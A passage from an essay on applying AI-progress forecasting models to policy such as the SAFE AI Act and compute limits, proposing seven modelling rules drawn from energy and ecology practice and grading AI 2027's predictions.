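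Such models apply quite directly to the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft now in Congress that would let the US government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

If that delay applied to the limits on capability growth and the bill became law today, the limits would come before the AC in six of the nine cases in the uplift table. If Congress took six months to pass the bill, the total delay would be 24 months and the limits would come first in only three cases. Shortening the delay after passage from 18 months to six would then raise that count to eight. These counts aren't probabilities, but they are a good reason for Congress to consider the start date as carefully as the power itself. The comparison would hold even if the formula were wrong by several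 months in every case, although the exact counts would change.

The model could also help regulators set a first limit on compute. To halve the pace of progress that companies would achieve with their present compute, regulators would need to cut that compute about 2.4-fold, according to the slowdown formula with the AI Futures Model's median result. The ends of the 80% interval imply cuts of 2.2-fold and 3.6-fold. This range is usable, although companies could partly defeat the limit by moving chips from customers to research.

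Regulators could soon revise their first estimate by measuring progress. The AI Futures Project puts current progress at 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If regulators aimed to halve that to 7.5 but measured 11, they could tighten the limit. They would need tests of unreleased systems, since otherwise they would learn about faster progress only months later.

Whether half the present pace is the right target depends on how dangerous faster progress would be, what people would lose by waiting for better medicine or higher incomes, and whether China would slow down too. The uplift formula and the AI Futures Model include none of these factors, and GATE could help estimate only the lost income.

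## Working rules for models used in policy

A government that uses these models to choose the start date of a law, or the size of a cut in compute, could easily repeat the mistakes in the earlier examples. Forecasters overlooked a bug that moved a date by nine months, and American cities paid for planning models that their planners never used. Modellers in ecology, energy and environmental policy have developed methods to prevent such mistakes. For AI they suggest seven rules:

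1. State which decision the model is for and what its forecasts assume.
2. Grade the evidence for each parameter, and choose the values before seeing the results.
3. Publish the code, the version history and a complete description.
4. Add detail only if it makes the model easier to test or could change the decision.
5. Run rival models on the same inputs.
6. Score old predictions in public.
7. Find out who chose the assumptions and who gains from them.

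### The decision and the condition

Huntington (2021), in *Model Evaluation for Policy Insights*, lists several ways to misuse a model. The first is to apply it to a problem far from the one it was built for. This can happen unnoticed in AI forecasts, because the date the Automated Coder arrives depends on what governments do in the meantime.

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its forecast dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as regulation. Its supplementary materials implied that the dates were adjusted for them, but the forecasters had hardly considered such slowdowns, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. All their forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

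An official deciding whether to slow AI down needs exactly that forecast. A labour ministry deciding how many programmers to train needs one that includes the chance of a slowdown. For example, Halstead gives a 60% chance of an AC by January 2030 at full speed. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 25% chance that governments intervene strongly, and that this would lower the figure to 20%. Its own estimate is then

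0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

The clarification is welcome, but it makes older forecasts harder to compare with new ones, since they may differ partly because the question changed. GATE does better on this rule, because Epoch AI has always presented its results as conditional. Both groups could go further by naming a decision and how much error is acceptable when making it. For instance, a forecast might be good enough to choose between a 12-month and a 24-month rule, but not between 18 months and 20.

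### Grading the evidence for each parameter

A table of inputs makes a World Bank statistic and a guess about the human brain look equally solid. The NUSAP method, which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerry Ravetz set out in 1990, prevents this by attaching five labels to each number: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. METR's result for its new recruits would read as follows:

- **Numeral:** 1.04
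- **Unit:** speed with AI divided by speed without it
- **Spread:** 0.92 to 1.18
- **Assessment:** probably too low, because developers who benefited most dropped out
- **Pedigree:** a randomised experiment with 47 developers, none of them at a leading AI company

To assess a parameter's pedigree, experts score the evidence for it from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong) on several criteria. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, defines the parameter's strength as the sum of these scores divided by the highest possible total.

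*Uncertainty management in complex models* (Van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues, 2002) applies this to TIMER, an energy model with 300 inputs. A sensitivity analysis showed that about a third of the inputs noticeably affected carbon dioxide emissions. The researchers picked 39 parameters, sorted them into 18 groups and asked 19 experts at a two-day workshop to score the strength of the evidence for them. They then plotted these scores against sensitivity. Three parameters came close to what they called the danger zone, where a parameter has a large effect and weak evidence: population, structural change in the economy, and energy efficiency gains that happen regardless of price.

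The table below does the same for the three-parameter uplift formula, using illustrative scores on four criteria from PBL's example. The last column repeats the first-order sensitivity indices calculated earlier.

| Parameter | Closeness to the quantity wanted | Data | Method | Independent checks | Strength | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present uplift | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 49% |
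| Doubling time | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 35% |
| Uplift at AC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 11% |

Present uplift ranks first if parameters are judged only by how strongly they affect the model's results. Considering pedigree, the quality of the evidence behind each parameter, also draws attention to the doubling time, which matters nearly as much and has much weaker support. Kokotajlo reached his estimate of five months by lengthening the figure from staff surveys, partly out of deference to two other researchers who had a subjective sense that uplift was growing more slowly.

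The uplift at AC has the weakest evidence and seems to matter least, but Van der Sluijs and colleagues warn against dismissing such parameters. Modellers may have represented a poorly understood quantity badly, and a better model could be more sensitive to it.

GATE's appendix explains nearly all its parameter values, but it doesn't rate the evidence for them on a common scale. It also gives the productivity of software research to three significant figures (0.0307), although that parameter's range spans a factor of a million.

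Good labels don't stop modellers from choosing values that give the answer they want. With Kokotajlo's medians, the uplift formula gives 21 months. Changing the doubling time from five months to six and the uplift at AC from 20 to 32 gives 30 months, and both new values are defensible. Modellers usually guard against this by writing the values down before running the model. The AI Futures Project's forecasters say that, with the one exception mentioned earlier, they tried not to look at results before choosing values, but nobody outside the group can check this. Posting a dated public file of parameter values before the first run would solve the problem with almost no effort.

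### Code, versions and documentation

Ecologists created the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details) because they had trouble with simulations that nobody could rebuild from the published description. It is a standard format with seven parts: the model's purpose, the things it represents, the order of events, the main design ideas, the starting values, the input data and the submodels. In *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020) argue that most of the protocol suits any simulation, and they recommend giving the basis for every parameter value.

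They found that modellers tend to describe the model in their heads instead of the program on their computer, and they offer the motto "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does." The AI 2027 model had this problem when Lifland meant to interpolate one quantity and the program interpolated another.

GATE's paper contains most of what ODD asks for, but its table of inputs and the text that explains them don't always match:

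| Parameter | Default in the table | Default in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on software efficiency | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Response of software progress to spending (λ) | 0.0625, which is outside the stated range of 0.14 to 1 | 0.14 |
| Compute gap | 0.55 | 0.52 in the heading, 0.55 in the explanation |
| Fall in the value of extra consumption (η) | 1.45 | 1.45 in the heading, 1.5 in the explanation |
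| World output | $110 trillion | $105 trillion in the heading, $110 trillion in the explanation |
| Share of chips lost each year | Missing | 30% |

Most of these are harmless, but two could mislead anyone rebuilding the model from the paper. In the row for λ, the default and the bottom of the range appear to be swapped. With λ at 0.0625 and everything else at its default, software efficiency would initially grow by 12% a year instead of 70%. The software ceiling matters for policy because, under the permanent cap of 10²⁸ operations discussed earlier, AI eventually covers 25% of the distance to full automation if the ceiling is 10,000 and 42% if it is 100,000.

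The derivation of the ceiling on chip efficiency also contains a slip. The appendix converts the energy efficiency of chips from 4-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, which lowers it, but then uses the 4-bit figure in the calculation. The 16-bit figure would give a ceiling of about 10²² operations per year per dollar, a tenth of the default. GATE's range includes both values, so the slip doesn't invalidate the model, but it shows why modellers should generate a paper's tables directly from the program's settings.

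The AI Futures Project announces its model changes in blog posts, but an important one can be hard to spot. Its August update lists a correction under minor code changes. Earlier versions had assumed that today's rate of progress was what people would achieve without AI, which would have made the forecast dates too early as AI's contribution grew. A version history showing how much each change moved the median date would let readers see which corrections matter.

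### When to add detail

*Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020), a manifesto by 22 researchers, gives an extreme example of unhelpful detail. The US Department of Energy used 286 sub-models with thousands of parameters to assess a proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, and regulators wanted a prediction covering a million years. But the time water would take to seep down to the waste was uncertain by a factor of a thousand, so the other detail hardly mattered.

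A parameter is worth adding if it lets somebody check the model against data that the old version couldn't address, or if some plausible value of it would change the decision. The AI Futures Project's simulation of training runs passes this test, because without it the model gave the wrong response to a cut in compute. Most of the model's other parameters fail if the only question is when the Automated Coder will arrive, since a model with three parameters gives about the same date.

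The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, used a similar test for its scenarios of advanced AI. It began with 25 factors that could change major decisions and kept nine that were reasonably independent of one another. Each factor is either true or false, so the cut reduced the number of combinations from about 34 million to 512.

Which factors a model can leave out depends heavily on the decision it is meant to inform. One omitted factor was a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month, dropped on the grounds that it mostly raises the chance of misalignment. Someone designing an inspection system would have kept it, because inspectors who need several months to react would be too late.

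### Rival models on common inputs

When two models give different dates, the cause may be their inputs or their equations. *Intercomparison of Open Electricity System Capacity Expansion Models* (2024) notes that studies of a single model often vary the inputs but rarely the structure. This is partly because a team working on one model finds it hard to identify alternative structures.

Energy modellers have compared their models since the 1970s through the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University. A working group designs a study around a policy question, modelling teams run their models on it, and everyone discusses why the results differ. The forum requires the teams to disclose important assumptions and judgements, and it tries to show why experts disagree without pushing them towards a consensus. When electricity modellers ran several models on the same dataset, some of the remaining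 differences in results came from details such as how full the batteries had to be at the end of a simulation.

Huntington thinks such comparisons have become harder as models have grown, because modellers struggle to explain why complex models disagree. He also says that when the interested parties can't follow a model, somebody tends to commission a new study with different assumptions, and the two sides fight over the studies.

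AI modellers have compared their conclusions informally, but a proper comparison would start with shared inputs. GATE, the AI Futures Model and METR's eight-parameter model could all use the same growth in chips, the same present growth in software efficiency and the same tenfold cut in compute. The teams would first have to agree on a common output, since GATE reports world output, the AI Futures Model reports the date of the AC, and METR's model reports the share of research that AI has automated. GATE's planner also chooses how many chips to buy, so Epoch AI would have to switch that choice off to impose the shared growth in chips. If the models' estimates of the cut's effect still differed by years, a government would know that better measurements of chips and software alone wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

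### Scoring AI 2027

Weather forecasters have tested millions of forecasts against reality, and Saltelli and colleagues consider weather models perhaps the best-known example of models that serve society well. AI forecasters have far fewer chances to learn, which makes it important to use them. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with events up to the end of 2025 and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August the group raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the individual results were:

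| Prediction in AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind | About seven months |
| By mid-2026, China merges its AI projects and gives priority to acquiring compute | No sign of it |

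A pace of 50% means something took twice as long as predicted. When the group published the scenario in April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. It reached $500 billion in about six months instead of the predicted two, a pace of roughly one third.

The overall figure depends on how the graders combine such results. In February they averaged within categories first and got between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. The graders used categories because they are less unsure about compute than about what a given amount of it can achieve. That is a reasonable argument, but the choice moved the result by up to 26 percentage points.

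The graders also changed which predictions they scored. In August they left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor SWE-bench result, and the compute predictions for late 2025. They skipped the largest Chinese company's compute for lack of data. Readers therefore can't attribute the whole rise from 65% to faster progress, although old predictions do become less informative and dropping compute may have lowered the score. Graders can avoid this problem by committing to the questions and weights when they publish the forecast.

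The biggest miss in August was public salience, or how much attention people pay to AI. The survey the graders used showed no progress, but AI seemed to them much more salient than a year earlier, so they wondered whether they had picked a bad measure. They may be right, but forecasters are more likely to question a measure when it contradicts their forecast.

A forecast's grade can also depend on which version is graded. Progress in METR's time horizons was at 104% of the pace predicted by a central path from the original timelines model, but at 66% of the pace predicted by the curve the forecasters had published, which contained an error. Whoever grades a forecast should use the version that readers saw and report any corrected version separately.

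Even a perfect score would tell us little about takeoff. Suppose that one model has superintelligence arriving three months after the AC and another ten years after, but that both have the same trends up to the AC. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(data | fast takeoff) / P(data | slow takeoff)

Both models assign the same probability to the 2025 and 2026 data, so the ratio of those probabilities is 1 and the odds don't change. The graders expected that even at the end of 2026, it would be hard to be highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

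Converting the pace into a date gives a misleadingly narrow range, because the calculation stretches the scenario's whole timetable by one factor without correcting any other errors in it. AI 2027 placed coding automation about 21 months after publication, so it would arrive in March 2027 at 90% of that pace and in October 2027 at 70%, a range of only seven months. In February the graders stretched the timetable at a pace of 65%, which put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, the range moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

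It would also help if outsiders did more of the grading and scored several forecasters on the same questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, scores respondents to a public survey on the same questions. They expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 81%, but underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. The AI 2027 forecasters had also been too optimistic about SWE-bench, so they were not alone in that mistake.

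### Who chose the assumptions

A sensitivity analysis shows how the results change with the inputs, but it can't show whether the modellers asked the right question or had a reason to prefer one answer. Andrea Saltelli and his colleagues developed sensitivity auditing to cover this. Auditors follow a seven-rule checklist:

- Check whether the mathematics is there mainly to impress.
- Hunt for unstated assumptions.
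- Look for uncertainty that somebody has exaggerated or played down.
- Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do.
- Aim for transparency.
- Check that the model addresses the right problem.
- Explore the whole range of assumptions.

The 2020 manifesto presents similar ideas as five things to mind: assumptions, hubris, framing, consequences and unknowns. Under framing, it describes how the US Army Corps of Engineers used a model of shoreline erosion to justify beach protection projects. The model couldn't realistically predict how waves erode a beach or how well adding sand would work, but people could easily adjust it to make a particular project look worthwhile. Under consequences, it criticises the British estimate of 510,000 Covid deaths for suggesting more precision than the modellers had. Varying just one parameter gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000.

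The people who choose the AI Futures Model's parameters also campaign on AI policy. The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 and proposals for domestic regulation in August, and Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Slow progress would make their proposals less urgent. People who expect a fast takeoff would naturally want to slow it down, so their campaigning isn't evidence of bias. But a senator who hears the forecast and the proposal from the same witness should ask how the forecast changes when someone else chooses the parameters.

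The auditor should also look at AI companies. The highest estimates of coding uplift come from Anthropic's surveys of its staff. A company seeking investment benefits if people believe its AI is very productive, but it may lose if that belief leads to regulation, so it isn't obvious whether its interests would bias the estimate up or down.

A government could ask a critic of Plan A, such as Séb Krier, to choose his own values for the model's parameters and publish both sets of results. If the conclusions hold under both, it matters less who built the model. Some critics may also reject the equations, for example because they doubt that effective compute determines capability. The government then needs a rival model.

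### The cost of the rules, and false authority

All this takes time. The TIMER workshop took 19 experts two days, not counting preparation, and covered 39 of 300 inputs. Grimm and colleagues report that a full ODD description is typically five to ten pages long, and that authors may feel the work isn't worth the trouble. AI forecasters are few and busy. The AI Futures Project did not publish its second-quarter update until mid-August, partly because its staff were finishing Plan A. Measurements in this field can be out of date after six months, so a forecast might be too old to use by the time it passes a slow audit.

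More seriously, the rules could make a weak model look trustworthy, since a modeller can fully document an equation that is wrong. An official may also mistake a strength score of 0.50 for a measurement, when it is an average of opinions. In the TIMER exercise, most averages fell between 0.3 and 0.6, so the scores barely separated good evidence from bad.

Matching the effort to the stakes answers the first objection. A blog post need only state the condition, date the version and put the weakest input next to the headline result, which takes an afternoon. A law that limits compute for an entire industry justifies an independent audit and a comparison of models. Even then, auditors can start with the few parameters that most affect the results in a sensitivity analysis.

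The worry about false authority is harder to dismiss, but models already impress people without any of these rules, as AI 2027's best-known graph did. Publishing low pedigree scores and failed predictions makes a model look less authoritative, if officials see them alongside the forecast. Auditors must also be free to conclude that a model can't answer the question. Saltelli and colleagues commend the US epidemiologist Anthony Fauci for telling a politician during the pandemic that "there is no number-answer to your question".
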